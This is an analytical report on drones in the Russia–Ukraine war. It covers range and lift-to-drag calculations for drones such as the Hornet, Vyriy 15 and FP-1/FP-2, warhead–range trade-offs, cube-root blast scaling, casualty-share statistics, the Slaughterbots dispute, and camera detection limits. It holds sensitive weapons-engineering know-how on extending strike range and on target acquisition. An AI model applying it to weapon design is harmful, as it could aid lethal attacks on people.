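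At 60 per cent efficiency, the Hornet would need a lift-to-drag ratio of just under 10 to cover 160 km, the distance at which its strikes have occurred, and about 8 to cover 130 km, the low end of Russian estimates. Both ratios are ordinary for a small aircraft. At full weight with a single 1.9 kg pack, it would need a ratio of about 25, which is typical of a glider, so it probably carries several packs.

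The most surprising figure is for the Vyriy 15, a quadcopter that reportedly hit a target 110 km away in July 2026. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company made its targeting module, said the drone had a bigger, denser battery and a 0.8 kg warhead instead of the usual 5 kg one. Euromaidan Press thought these changes were not enough to explain the range and inferred that the drone also had a wing, which Azhnyuk had not mentioned. The formula supports this inference, because even if a battery with 230 watt-hours per kilogram made up 60 per cent of the take-off weight, the drone would need an effective lift-to-drag ratio of about 3.6 to fly that far, which is high for a bare quadcopter with an external warhead.

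Petrol gives drones a much longer range. The propeller-driven Shahed is usually said to fly about 2,000 km, close to the third case. Ukraine's FP-1 now flies further. TWZ's *Ukraine Carried Out Its Deepest Drone Strike On Russia Ever* (2026) quotes a claim by its maker, Fire Point, that it can fly 3,400 km with a 60 kg payload. At the efficiency and lift-to-drag ratio in the table, fuel would have to make up about 47 per cent of the take-off weight. Long-haul airliners take off with a similar share, so the claimed range would not require unusual technology.

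Flying faster also reduces range. In August 2026 a jet-powered Shahed flew about 960 km before Ukrainian air defence shot it down, a record for the type according to Militarnyi's *Jet-Powered Shahed Breaks Record Distance, Reaches Volyn for the First Time* (2026).

### Trading the warhead for range

Every kilogram of warhead replaces a kilogram of battery or fuel, unless the whole aircraft grows. The generic fixed-wing battery drone loses about 3.5 km of range for each percentage point of take-off weight moved from battery to warhead. If the airframe takes 40 per cent of the weight, the drone can fly 106 km with a 30 per cent payload and 176 km with a 10 per cent payload.

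Fire Point, for example, gave up range to carry a heavier payload when it rebuilt its FP-1 drone as the FP-2. The figures come from Fire Point or from Ukrainian officials and reporters.

| Version | Warhead | Range |
|---|---|---|
| First FP-1 | 60 kg | 1,000 km |
| First FP-2 | 105 kg | 200 km |
| FP-2 with new wing | 200 kg | 370 km |
| FP-2 with new wing | 105 kg | 700 km |
| FP-1, 2026 version | 60 kg | 3,400 km |

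Sources conflict on the range of the older models. The table's figure for the first FP-1 comes from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s $50,000 drone just did what only $500,000 munitions could*, but Militarnyi's *Fire Point Introduces FP-2 Frontline Strike Drone* gives the FP-1 1,400 km. The newer FP-2's range is also uncertain. *Ukrainian defence company Fire Point presents upgraded FP-1/2 drones with extended range* (Khrystoforov, 2026) gave the two figures above in June. *To Fly Attack Drones 2,100 Miles Inside Russia* (Axe, 2026) reported that the company promised about 690 km with the full 200 kg in a late July release.

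The first FP-2 carried a warhead 45 kg heavier than the FP-1's and had at most a fifth of the FP-1's range, a larger drop than the added weight alone would suggest. A bigger warhead leaves less room in the fuselage for fuel. Fire Point's engineers added fuel tanks to the wings, which allowed both a bigger warhead and a longer range. An operator steers some FP-2s by radio, so the radio link may also have limited their range.

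### Batteries improve slowly and chips improve fast

In 2012 Hepperle wrote that the lithium-ion systems then available stored up to 200 watt-hours per kilogram, and thought further development might raise that to about 250. The textbook's current figures and the Hornet's battery fall within that range. Growth from 200 to 250 over 14 years is 1.6 per cent a year. Computing power that doubles every two years, the slower version of Moore's law, grows by 41 per cent a year and would have increased 128-fold in the same period. If it doubled only every four years, it would still have increased elevenfold.

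Better cells are available at a higher price. The American company Amprius began delivering cells with about 450 watt-hours per kilogram in 2022. If armies could afford them in every drone, both battery ranges in the table of worked cases would more than double. Even measured up to these cells, however, specific energy has grown by only about 6 per cent a year since 2012. Lithium-sulphur and lithium-oxygen batteries could store more energy per kilogram, and Hepperle expected lithium-sulphur batteries to reach mobile uses, including unmanned aircraft, within about 20 years.

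The gap between growth in computing and improvement in battery-powered flight is the best argument for forecasting range separately from AI trends. A forecaster who assumed in 2012 that battery-powered range would grow as fast as computing would now expect the generic winged drone to fly about 13,600 km on one charge, far enough to cross an ocean.

### What on-board AI costs in power

Running AI drains a drone's battery further, as *UAVs Meet Agentic AI* warned, but the loss is small for the vision software on most attack drones. In *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance*, Niculescu, Lamberti and colleagues (2026) flew a 27-gram drone that steered and avoided obstacles with an onboard neural network. Computation took less than 1.6 per cent of the drone's power.

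Larger drones can carry computers that use more power. In *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026), a program that finds small objects in aerial images drew 11.4 watts on a compact computer. The Hornet's published weight, speed and range imply that it uses about 800 watts in cruise. Running the same program would use about 1.5 per cent of that and shorten the drone's range by a little over 2 km.

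Computing takes a larger share of a drone's power when designers choose an unsuitable computer. *The Role of Compute in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2019) found that the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent across four computers, two of which were built around laptop- and desktop-class processors. Running a small language model need not take such a large share. *Agentic AI Meets Edge Computing in Autonomous UAV Swarms* (Nguyen, Truong and Le, 2026), which simulated drones searching a wildfire area, assumed 10 watts for running one and 165 watts for flying at 15 metres a second.

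Carrying a computer can take more of a drone's power than running it. *A Framework for Analyzing Fog-Cloud Computing Cooperation Applied to Information Processing* (2019) calculated that a computer and its battery weighing 250 grams would add about 9 watts to the power a half-kilogram multirotor needs to fly, and 23 watts for a 3 kg multirotor.

Faster computing sometimes saves energy overall. A drone that maps its surroundings as it flies has to go slowly if it processes images slowly, and it uses power the whole time it is in the air. *MAVBench* (2019) found that processing five times as fast cut one drone's energy use to nearly a quarter. An attack drone that already cruises at its best speed would save little energy this way.

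### Where the extra range of 2026 came from

DroneXL (2026) traces the growth in FPV drone range. Early in the war, the drones reached perhaps 3 to 5 km. Better radio links, drones that relay the signal and larger batteries extended that to 10 to 20 km, and a pilot set a record of 22 km in October 2023. About 20 km then looked like the practical limit for a bare quadcopter. In May 2026 the Ukrainian fundraiser Serhii Sternenko, an adviser to the defence minister, wrote that FPV drones routinely covered 50 to 70 km, and Ukrainian units reported hits at 102 and 103 km. Nobody has independently verified the 102 km strike, although several Ukrainian developers considered it plausible.

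Better links were the main cause of the early growth in range, because the first FPV drones lost their signal before they ran out of power. Better links still extend range. In 2025, Russian forces used fixed-wing Molniya drones to carry smaller drones or relay their signals more than 25 km, according to the Institute for the Study of War. A Ukrainian FPV drone with a satellite terminal can carry 1.5 kg for 70 km, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Unveils New FPV Drone Using Starlink for Satellite-Controlled Operations*.

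Even with a relay, a quadcopter with an ordinary battery cannot reach a target 100 km away. The main change was to the airframe. Ukrainian developers added a wing that carries the drone through the cruise and detaches near the target, so the drone is agile again for the attack. Russian engineers used a fixed ring instead, and their drone reaches about 50 km, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia put a hula hoop on its attack drone* (2026). The maker of the Blyskavka, a Ukrainian attack drone, credits a new, smoother cowling with about 30 per cent more range, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Blyskavka kamikaze drone gets new detail*.

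The Vyriy 15's gain in range, from 19 km to 110 km, is a factor of 5.8, which can be roughly divided among battery chemistry, the battery's share of the weight, and aerodynamics. If its cells store 40 per cent more energy per kilogram than those of a basic drone, and the lighter warhead lets the battery's share of the weight rise from 35 to 60 per cent, those changes multiply the range by 1.4 and 1.7, or 2.4 together. Aerodynamics would have to supply the remaining factor of 2.4. That is more than the 30 to 50 per cent gain that an American designer of winged quadcopters measured, but less than the tripling that Russian sources claim for the ring, so the split is uncertain. Chemistry would be the smallest of the three factors unless the old battery was very poor.

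Software made the Vyriy 15's range more usable but did not extend it. Its module let it home in on its target despite jamming, which would otherwise probably have cut the link during the attack. The module therefore raised the chance of a hit, while the wing raised the chance of reaching the target.

The long-range drones followed a similar course. Euromaidan Press' *A $50k Ukrainian drone just hit a refinery 2,500 km inside Russia* (2026) attributes the FP-1's longer range to bigger wings and more fuel. Axe adds that official photographs show tanks bolted on top of the wing, a quick fix that adds some drag. Fire Point has also begun to install AI but has not disclosed what the AI does.

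A forecaster who had treated 20 km as a physical limit on small drones would have been wrong by a factor of five. Hobbyists had been building winged quadcopters for years, and a forecaster could have used the range formula to predict a large gain from their better lift-to-drag ratio before any Ukrainian unit tried the design. A forecaster following AI trends, who saw range grow fivefold during a year of rapid AI progress, could easily have credited AI by mistake.

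### How deep Ukraine can strike

Ukrainian drones hit an airbase 650 km away in 2022 and a refinery 1,500 km away in 2024, according to defence ministry figures in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine extends drone strike range into Russia by 170%* (2026). By April 2026 the record was 1,750 km. In July about seven drones reached Omsk in Siberia, 2,500 km from the border, and damaged a refinery that accounts for roughly a tenth of Russia's oil refining.

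The deepest reported strike came on 9 September 2026, against a gas facility 3,200 km away in Novy Urengoy. Fire Point said its FP-1 drone carried out the strike, according to Kyiv Independent's *New record set* (2026). TWZ found no confirmation of this claim and noted that Ukraine has launched drones from inside Russia before. A launch from Ukraine seems more likely, given Fire Point's statement and because *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) recorded another strike at almost 3,000 km in November.

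Along a front of fixed length, extending a drone's reach from 20 to 100 km gives the defender five times the area to protect. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) argues that Russia can no longer solve this problem by moving its depots further back, because lorries still have to drive through the area within the drones' reach. Middle-strike drones have therefore become a serious threat to Russian supplies.

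A longer flight also gives the defender more time and more chances to spot the drones. A slow propeller drone needs many hours to reach Omsk, and Russia reportedly had a radar plane and a stealth fighter looking for the drones in the July raid. The drones got through, apparently because they flew so low.

### Distance in a war over Taiwan

The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest. An FPV drone launched from a Taiwanese beach can attack landing craft near the shore but cannot reach a Chinese port. A Hornet could just about cross. Middle-strike drones based on the Chinese coast can reach much of western Taiwan.

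American forces would start from much further away. Okinawa is about 600 km from Taiwan, and Guam about 2,700 km. *Swarms over the Strait*, a 2024 report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, considered these distances and argued that the United States could not simply copy the short-range drones that had been so effective in Ukraine. Short-range drones would have to be on the island, or on ships close to it, before the fighting started.

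The limit has since moved. The 3,200 km strike, if it was launched from Ukraine, covered more than the distance from Guam to Taiwan with a cheap propeller drone. But Ukraine was attacking a gas plant, which is a fixed target. At an assumed 200 km/h, a drone from Guam would take more than 13 hours to reach Taiwan, and a ship moving at 15 knots could travel almost 400 km in that time. To find the ship, the drone would need updated information during the flight or the ability to search a large area when it arrived. Better AI would help with that, but it would have to run on an aircraft that carries so much fuel for the long flight that it has little capacity left for sensors or explosives.

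### An export rule based on range and payload

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement dating from 1987, already sorts weapons by range and payload. Its 35 members restrict exports of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. The strictest category covers complete systems that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and members start with a strong presumption against exporting them. Governments have more discretion over a second category, which includes drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload.

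The regime's founders chose 500 kg as the approximate weight of a simple nuclear warhead. A rule like this is useful because an inspector can check weight and fuel capacity, and a software update does not change them. The regime also accounts for the trade-off between payload and range, so a seller cannot escape the strict category just by quoting the range with a heavier load.

The threshold of 500 kg carried 300 km suits cheap long-range drones badly. By its maker's figures, the FP-1 flies 11 times the threshold distance with about an eighth of the threshold payload. The FP-2 carries 200 kg, but by the lower of the two accounts it flies only 370 km with that load, so it could hardly carry 500 kg for 300 km. Both would fall into the second category. That classification makes sense if the concern is a single nuclear warhead, but nine FP-1s together carry more than 500 kg, and Fire Point claims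 to build 300 FP-1s and FP-2s a day. The Hornet, which carries about 5 kg for 160 km, falls below both range thresholds.

Range is also easier to change than the rule implies. A buyer could bolt a fuel tank onto the wing of a drone sold with a range of 250 km, much as Fire Point did. Governments have also loosened the categories. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat some drones from the strict category as if they belonged to the second, provided they could not fly faster than 800 km/h, a limit that every propeller drone in this war would meet.

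The regime restricts exports but not what a country makes for itself. Russia has been a member since 1995 and builds its own versions of the Shahed. Iran, which designed the drone, never joined the regime.

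## Payload and destructive effect

Replacing part of a drone's warhead with battery lets it fly longer but makes its explosion smaller. How much the smaller explosion matters depends on the target and how close the drone gets to it.

### Why effect grows more slowly than explosive mass

An explosion in open air spreads its energy through a volume, and volume grows with the cube of the radius. Producing the same blast pressure at twice the distance therefore takes about eight times as much explosive. Engineers call this cube-root scaling:

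blast radius = constant × (explosive mass)^(1/3)

The area inside that radius grows with its square, so eight times the explosive affects only four times as much ground. Eight one-kilogram charges whose effects do not overlap cover twice as much ground as one eight-kilogram charge.

The rule describes only blast. A shell does much of its damage with fragments of its steel case, which can injure people well beyond the reach of the blast, and an anti-tank warhead concentrates its energy on a small spot. Both effects let a small charge do more damage than the rule suggests, but only to targets that fragments or a narrow hole can disable.

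### When accuracy can replace explosive

If a weapon misses, its blast has to reach the target from a distance, so the explosive needed grows with the cube of the miss distance. Halving that distance reduces the explosive needed by seven eighths. Even doubling explosive power, the most that O'Hanlon expected by 2040, would help only about as much as reducing the miss distance by 21 per cent.

Better accuracy stops reducing the amount of explosive needed once a weapon can hit its target directly. The weapon must still carry enough to destroy the target, which is little for a person, a lorry or a radar antenna but a great deal for a bridge, a deep shelter or a large building. In 2022 Ukraine repeatedly hit the Antonivskyi Bridge near Kherson with American guided rockets carrying warheads of about 90 kg. The holes closed the bridge to heavy vehicles, but it stood until November, when retreating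 Russian troops apparently blew it up. The rockets were already accurate to within a few metres, so better aim would have added little.

Watling (2025) explains in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* that Ukrainian planners also distinguish between soft and hard targets. Drones are often the most efficient weapon against soft targets, which fragments can destroy. For hard targets, such as drone pilots in dug-in positions, the planners value laser-guided shells. A drone could carry a large enough warhead, but Watling notes that the drone's size and cost would make interception likely. The practical limit on payload therefore depends partly on air defence.

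Watling reports that eight to ten artillery rounds are generally considered enough to be sure of destroying a soft target. A standard 155 mm shell contains about 7 kg of explosive, so those rounds contain 56 to 70 kg. An FPV drone carries up to 1.5 kg, according to Jajcay. If one hit is enough, the drone needs about a fortieth as much explosive. Even if only 43 per cent of sorties hit, as on Jajcay's team, drones would use less than a fifteenth as much on average. The comparison somewhat favours the drones, because the artillery figure is for near certainty and the drone figure is an average.

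Some targets supply most of the destructive energy themselves. TNT releases about 1.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, a tenth as much as burning jet fuel, and is destructive because it releases that energy quickly. A small warhead that ignites a fuel tank can therefore start a fire that releases far more energy than the warhead. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* summarises a RUSI study that found Ukraine often prioritises sites with flammable or sensitive materials, where a few drones can cause cascading damage. If each of the seven or so drones that reached the Omsk refinery carried a 60 kg warhead, the warheads together weighed less than one 500 kg bomb.

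Middle-strike drones also have many targets that do not require a large bomb. According to RBC-Ukraine (2026), Ukraine carried out more than 350 medium-range strikes in March 2026, of which 143 targeted logistics facilities and warehouses, 52 targeted command posts and 20 targeted energy infrastructure.

### Payloads compared

*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a report for the French think tank Ifri, found that Ukraine's heavy bomber drones, which usually drop their munitions and return, carry 20 to 40 kg. The table compares these drones with other weapons, using published weights and cube-root scaling. It counts a drone's whole payload as explosive, which overstates the drones' destructive effect, and assumes that explosive makes up half the weight of a glide bomb, an aircraft bomb with wings and a guidance kit.

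| Weapon | Payload, shell or bomb (kg) | Explosive assumed (kg) | Blast radius relative to FPV drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Hornet middle-strike drone | 5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 155 mm artillery shell | 43 | 7 | 1.7 |
| Heavy bomber drone | 40 | 40 | 3.0 |
| FP-1 long-range drone | 60 | 60 | 3.4 |
| Shahed with heavier warhead | 90 | 90 | 3.9 |
| FP-2 with new wing | 200 | 200 | 5.1 |
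| Medium glide bomb | 500 | 250 | 5.5 |
| Large glide bomb | 1,500 | 750 | 7.9 |

The large glide bomb has 500 times as much explosive as the FPV drone but only about eight times the blast radius, so it uses its explosive inefficiently against scattered soldiers. However, it can bring down a concrete building, while the FPV drone may only damage a room. The shell is more dangerous to people in the open than its blast radius suggests, because most of its weight is steel that breaks into fragments.

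### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017, campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons released the film *Slaughterbots*. An executive in the film demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies to the person's head and kills with a small explosive charge. Terrorists then use such drones for mass killings. The film shows an extreme case of substituting accuracy for explosive, since a drone that always touches its victim needs only a tiny charge.

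The computer scientist Stuart Russell, the main person behind the film, defended its argument in an interview with Crowder (2017). If each drone needs a pilot, the number of pilots limits the number of attacks. Software removes that limit, much as it lets Google serve a billion customers without a billion employees, so the owner of the drones can kill as many people as they have drones for. Russell thought building them would take good engineering but no research breakthrough, and guessed that a wartime crash programme could do it in less than two years. He thought a drone that worked half the time would be good enough, and he knew of no effective defence against large swarms. He still thought a treaty would help, because the ban on chemical weapons stops their mass production even though they are easy to make.

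Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), who had led the group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied the following month in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (CNAS, 2017), calling the film "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology existed. According to Mind Matters (2018), he objected to four other assumptions: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments could not keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. In a further reply (CNAS, 2018), Scharre wrote that the two sides agreed on what was feasible but disagreed about how people and institutions would respond.

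Since then, the war in Ukraine has supported part of each argument. Small drones with small charges chase and kill individual people, and governments build them by the million. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone attacks on civilians around Kherson amounted to crimes against humanity. In that respect, the film was more realistic than the label "science fiction" implies. But Russell had said that anyone using tens of thousands of drones would have to make them autonomous, and Ukraine reached that scale by training more pilots. A terrorist group could not easily train that many, so autonomy may matter more to small groups than to armies.

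Scharre was right that defences would appear. Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) describes roads covered with anti-drone netting and patrolled by teams that hunt drones. Nets should work even better against the film's weapon, because a charge that small has to explode almost in contact with its victim. One Ukrainian soldier told Reuters that a drone had bounced off his helmet and exploded near his leg, shattering his knee. He survived, though the drone was probably much larger than those in the film. But Russell had warned that defenders would need their own drones ready wherever an attack might come, and few cities have the defences of a front line.

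The assumptions about terrorists remain the least tested. Scharre himself predicted more mass drone attacks by armed groups, after one group sent 13 homemade drones at a Russian air base in Syria. In 2025, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point still described extremists adopting Ukrainian methods as a potential threat. Choussat (2026) revives the film's argument and expects increasingly autonomous drones to overcome defences that exploit drones' reliance on radio links, satellite navigation and human guidance. That would weaken Scharre's case on defences, but terrorists would still need a supply of drones and the ability to organise a large attack.

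### Drones' share of casualties and losses

Estimates of the share of damage done by drones have risen sharply, but they measure different things. Kostiuk and colleagues put drones' share of casualties at under 10 per cent in 2022 and over 70 to 80 per cent by 2025. Their only cited source for that passage is an interview with the commander of a drone-control platoon. They also cite it for the claim that drones lead 70 to 80 per cent of combat "in selected sectors", so the casualty figure may not describe the whole front. Reuters repeated the casualty figure as "up to 80%", which is not independent confirmation. Kyiv Independent also gives around 80 per cent for 2026. The low starting point is plausible, since Euromaidan Press attributes about 80 per cent of casualties at the start of the full-scale war to artillery.

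RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (February 2025) estimated that tactical drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian systems. This figure covers equipment and does not separate damage from destruction.

The highest figures come from Mykhailo Fedorov. As defence minister in June 2026, he said drones made more than 90 per cent of all hits on Russian forces, according to Шподарева's *Дрони стали головною зброєю* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reported that by September, after leaving office, he put the share at over 95 per cent of battlefield strikes.

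| Who gave the figure | Drones' share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Kostiuk and colleagues, for 2022 | under 10% | casualties |
| Kostiuk and colleagues, for 2025 | over 70–80% | casualties |
| RUSI, February 2025 | 60–70% | Russian systems damaged or destroyed |
| Fedorov, June 2026 | over 90% | hits on Russian forces |
| Fedorov, September 2026 | over 95% | battlefield strikes |

A weapon's share of strikes can be much higher than its share of casualties. In June, Fedorov credited drone units with more than 800,000 verified targets since January, including soldiers, vehicles, artillery, warehouses, ground robots and other drones. A cheap Russian drone apparently counts the same as a rocket launcher. By his count, about 167,000 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in the same period. Even if drones caused all of those casualties, those soldiers would make up only about a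 fifth of the targets.

The figures also mix types of drone. Jajcay considered a 60 to 70 per cent share of casualties broadly accurate in mid-2025, but noted that it did not separate FPV drones from the rest. Heavy bomber drones can drop much bigger munitions, and Watling calls them one of the deadliest tools Ukraine has. Радіо Свобода's *Сили безпілотних систем* credits Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces with 35 per cent of targets hit, but ordinary brigades outside that branch fly drones too. None of these percentages measures how much reconnaissance drones help artillery. A soldier killed by a shell that a drone directed would normally count as an artillery casualty.

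Small warheads can also kill indirectly, by delaying the evacuation of wounded soldiers. A Kharkiv hospital's chief doctor told Reuters that the threat to vehicles had pushed the average evacuation time beyond three days. Euromaidan Press reports that FPV drones have changed the ratio of killed to wounded from the usual 1:3 to 2:1. Slow evacuation may explain part of that change, because a wound that a soldier would survive if treated within an hour can be fatal after three days.

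### A hit is not always a loss

Watling found that Ukrainian tanks with suitable added protection can survive 10 to 15 FPV drone hits with repairable damage. One platoon had used the same four captured Russian tanks for over a year, although the tanks took 2 to 12 hits per operation. Ukrainian analysts estimated that drones had destroyed only about half as many Russian artillery pieces as publicly claimed, because crews recovered and repaired many damaged guns.

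Drones have changed how armies use tanks. Watling reports that Ukrainian reconnaissance detected only 23 Russian tanks within 70 km of the front during most of August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern axis alone in May 2023. Russia later used more tanks in deliberate attacks. Counts of successful strikes don't measure this effect of drones, because a tank that stays hidden contributes little to an assault even if no drone hits it.

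Repeated attacks can partly make up for a small warhead. A Ukrainian drone hunter told Reuters about seeing 54 drones attack one target within an hour. If each had carried a 1.5 kg charge, the total would have been about 81 kg, roughly the weight of the warhead on one heavy Shahed.

### Drones and artillery together

Jajcay's account further complicates the statistics. He reports that the vast majority of his team's sorties were against targets that another weapon had already hit, usually a mortar or a munition dropped from a reusable drone. Fewer than 10% of missions achieved a precision strike that no other available weapon could have made. Jajcay could not recall attacking anything beyond mortar range.

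Such double strikes make it hard to tell how much of the destruction to attribute to drones. Suppose an army destroys 100 vehicles: 30 with drones alone, 20 with artillery alone and 50 with artillery followed by a drone. Drones account for 80 per cent of the losses if each is attributed to the last hit, and 30 per cent if each is attributed to the first. Jajcay describes only one team, so his proportions may not apply elsewhere. The second strike may still have been useful, because it could have turned repairable damage into a permanent loss.

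Watling found that FPV drones work best when combined with other weapons. Artillery still works in bad weather and heavy jamming, when most FPV drones do not, and its larger payloads can collapse fighting positions. Drones can pursue individual soldiers and moving vehicles that would not justify an artillery crew revealing its position. A defender facing both has to choose between digging in, which protects against drones, and moving, which may protect against artillery.

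The evidence that combined methods save lives is weaker. Ukrainian officers told Watling that attackers lost 5 to 10 per cent of their force in successful attacks that used these methods, and up to 50 per cent in unsuccessful assaults that did not. The attacks differed in outcome as well as method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the methods, and the figures come from two commanders.

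Senior officers in Ukrainian drone regiments told Watling that Ukraine uses FPV drones very inefficiently because it lacks alternatives. A shortage of shells can therefore contribute to a rise in drones' share of casualties. A force with plenty of artillery might inflict a smaller share of casualties with drones but do more damage overall.

### What payload alone would have predicted

Ukraine's 4.5 million FPV drones of 2025 could carry at most about 6,750 tonnes of explosive if each had a 1.5 kg charge. About 960,000 standard 155 mm shells contain the same amount, slightly fewer than the million artillery rounds the European Union promised Ukraine in 2023. A forecaster who knew only those weights would have expected FPV drones to supplement artillery, and probably not to cause most casualties.

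A forecaster who included accuracy and the hardness of targets would have done much better, predicting that small drones would do heavy damage to people, vehicles and exposed equipment, while bridges and deep shelters would still require large warheads. Everything needed for that forecast was in textbooks before the war, except how many drones would be built and how many would get through. In most of these strikes, the accuracy came from a human pilot watching a video feed, although an AI-trend forecaster could point out that better software can improve accuracy.

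## What sensors can and cannot detect

A pilot or a program can aim only at something the camera has recorded. What the camera records depends on its lens, the number of pixels, the light, the air and any obstacles. All of these take effect before an algorithm processes the image.

### Lenses and pixels

Because of the blur from a lens, the smallest angle between two points that it can still separate is about

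θ = 1.22 × λ / D

where θ is in radians, λ is the wavelength of the light and D is the width of the lens opening. With green light and an opening 5 mm wide, a camera can separate two points 500 metres away if they are about 7 cm apart. At 2 km, they have to be 27 cm apart.

On a small drone, the number of pixels usually limits detail more than the lens does. If a camera spreads 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree view, each pixel near the centre covers about half a metre at a distance of 500 metres, nearly eight times the blur from the lens. Manufacturers can therefore still gain detail by adding pixels.

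Thermal cameras have less to gain from more pixels. They record heat radiation with a wavelength about 18 times that of green light, so the same lens blurs it about 18 times as much. At that wavelength, even a lens 10 mm wide cannot separate points less than about 60 cm apart at 500 metres. A thermal camera with 640 pixels across a 40-degree view already records detail about that fine. It would need both more pixels and a wider, heavier lens to resolve finer detail.

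How much detail an observer needs depends on the task. In 1958 John Johnson, a US Army researcher, published the Johnson criteria, a set of thresholds that engineers still use. He measured how many pairs of dark and light stripes observers had to be able to distinguish across a target's smaller dimension to succeed at each task half the time. They needed one pair to detect that something was there, four to recognise it as a truck rather than a tank, and 6.4 to identify the model. A camera needs at least two pixels for each pair, so the minimums are about 2, 8 and 13 pixels.

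### A truck at 500 metres and at 2 kilometres

Suppose a truck 7 metres long and 3 metres high stands side-on to a drone. The number of pixels across it is

pixels = F × size / distance

where F is the focal length of the lens measured in pixels. It is 960 for the 90-degree camera described above, and about 3,580 for a camera with the same sensor and a 30-degree view.

| View | Distance | Truck in pixels | What an observer could do |
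|---|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees | 500 m | 13 × 6 | detect it |
| 90 degrees | 2 km | 3 × 1 | probably miss it |
| 30 degrees | 500 m | 50 × 21 | identify the model |
| 30 degrees | 2 km | 13 × 5 | detect it |

By Johnson's thresholds, an observer could recognise the truck from about 360 metres with the wide view and 1,340 metres with the narrow one. Reported lock-on distances, at which terminal guidance can take over, are in the same range. CSIS reports that a module from the Ukrainian company ZIR System locks on from 1 km away. A soldier who tested The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module found that it could track a moving target from 400 metres, according to Velhan in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*. These drones may have different lenses from those assumed here, and holding a lock can require less detail than recognition if the operator has already chosen the target. Still, a forecaster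 who applied this formula to an ordinary camera would have expected lock-on at hundreds of metres or about a kilometre.

The same formula gives shorter recognition distances for people, 60 and 220 metres, because a soldier is only about half a metre wide. An engineer quoted by Velhan said that soldiers on foot were especially difficult to recognise confidently without advanced optics.

A narrow view covers only about a fourteenth of the area of the wide one, so it can easily miss a target to one side. A second camera or a zoom lens would help but would add weight and expense.

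Johnson tested people, and neural networks may have different thresholds, but they also do worse on small objects. In COCO, a standard photo set for testing them, an object counts as small if its area is below 32 by 32 pixels. The truck is just above that size in the narrow view at 500 metres and far below it in the other three cases.

### Darkness, fog and trees

Light arrives as separate photons, and random variation in their number makes a dim image grainy. With a hundredth of the light, the ratio of signal to noise falls to a tenth. *Performance modeling of electro-optical devices for military target acquisition* (2019) calculated that the unaided eye could reliably detect targets up to 1.5 km away in daylight but only 0.5 km away under a full moon. An image intensifier, which amplifies faint light, extended the moonlit range to 2 km.

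Starlight is much weaker than moonlight. Frontier Precision's *DJI Zenmuse H20N Flyer*, a reseller's sheet for a civilian night camera, states that people and vehicles are clearly visible up to 150 metres away on a clear, starry night. This range is much shorter than the lock-on distances reported for attack drones.

Thermal cameras largely avoid this problem because people and engines give off their own heat. Trench Art's *Russian Troops Are Hiding from Ukraine’s Deadly Night-Vision Drones* reported in 2025 that more Ukrainian FPV drones were carrying small infrared sensors. Russian soldiers responded with blankets that trap body heat, but a drone can still spot an exposed arm or leg. Thermal contrast can also disappear naturally around dawn and dusk, when a parked vehicle can be as warm as the ground beside it.

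Fog is harder to overcome. For an object seen against the horizon, contrast falls exponentially with distance:

contrast = original contrast × e^(−3.9 × distance / visibility)

Visibility here means the distance at which 2 per cent of the contrast between an object and its background remains. When visibility is 10 km, 82 per cent of the contrast remains at 500 metres and 46 per cent at 2 km. When visibility is 1 km, the usual upper limit for fog, 14 per cent remains at 500 metres and 0.04 per cent at 2 km. An ordinary camera records 256 levels of brightness, and a difference of 0.04 per cent is much smaller than one level. Thermal cameras can often see through smoke and haze, but the droplets in dense fog are large enough to scatter heat radiation too.

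Obstacles block the view completely. If a drone flies at 100 metres, a row of 10-metre trees 2 km away hides the 220 metres of ground behind it. When the drone is 500 metres from the trees, they hide only about 55 metres. The pilot can see more by flying closer or higher, but a higher drone is easier for the enemy to detect.

Physical limits have been good predictors of how weather and obstacles affect sensors. CSIS found that fog, rain, snow and darkness could make standard optical and infrared sensors significantly less effective. Drones can use radar or sound instead, but these also have limits.

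### What better algorithms add

Software helps most when the camera has recorded a target that people or older programs overlook. In an infrared image, a distant target may fill only a few pixels, or less than one. *Filter design for small target detection on infrared imagery using normalized-cross-correlation layer* (2020) notes that some faulty pixels remain even after the best correction, and that most of them closely resemble real small targets.

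*Learning Dynamic Local Context Representations for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2024) compared several methods of detecting small targets in infrared images. The traditional methods missed more targets and raised many more false alarms than the neural networks. All the methods were tested on the same images, so the improvement came from software alone, but benchmark results don't show how large the gain would be in combat.

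Software can extract more information from video than from a single picture. Averaging 30 frames, about a second of video, reduces random noise by a factor of about 5.5 if the program can align them. Software can also follow a vehicle through clutter by predicting where it will reappear. It can sharpen a blurred image, but any added detail the camera didn't record is a guess based on other images.

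A program also doesn't get tired or distracted. In October 2026 a soldier told Радіо Свобода, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, that the AI could mark a target a kilometre away that the pilot might not see, possibly because on-board software processes the image before the radio link degrades it, while the pilot watches the transmitted version. According to CSIS, the defence ministry team that analyses drone footage on the ground likewise focuses its AI on small objects in poor footage, where people do worst.

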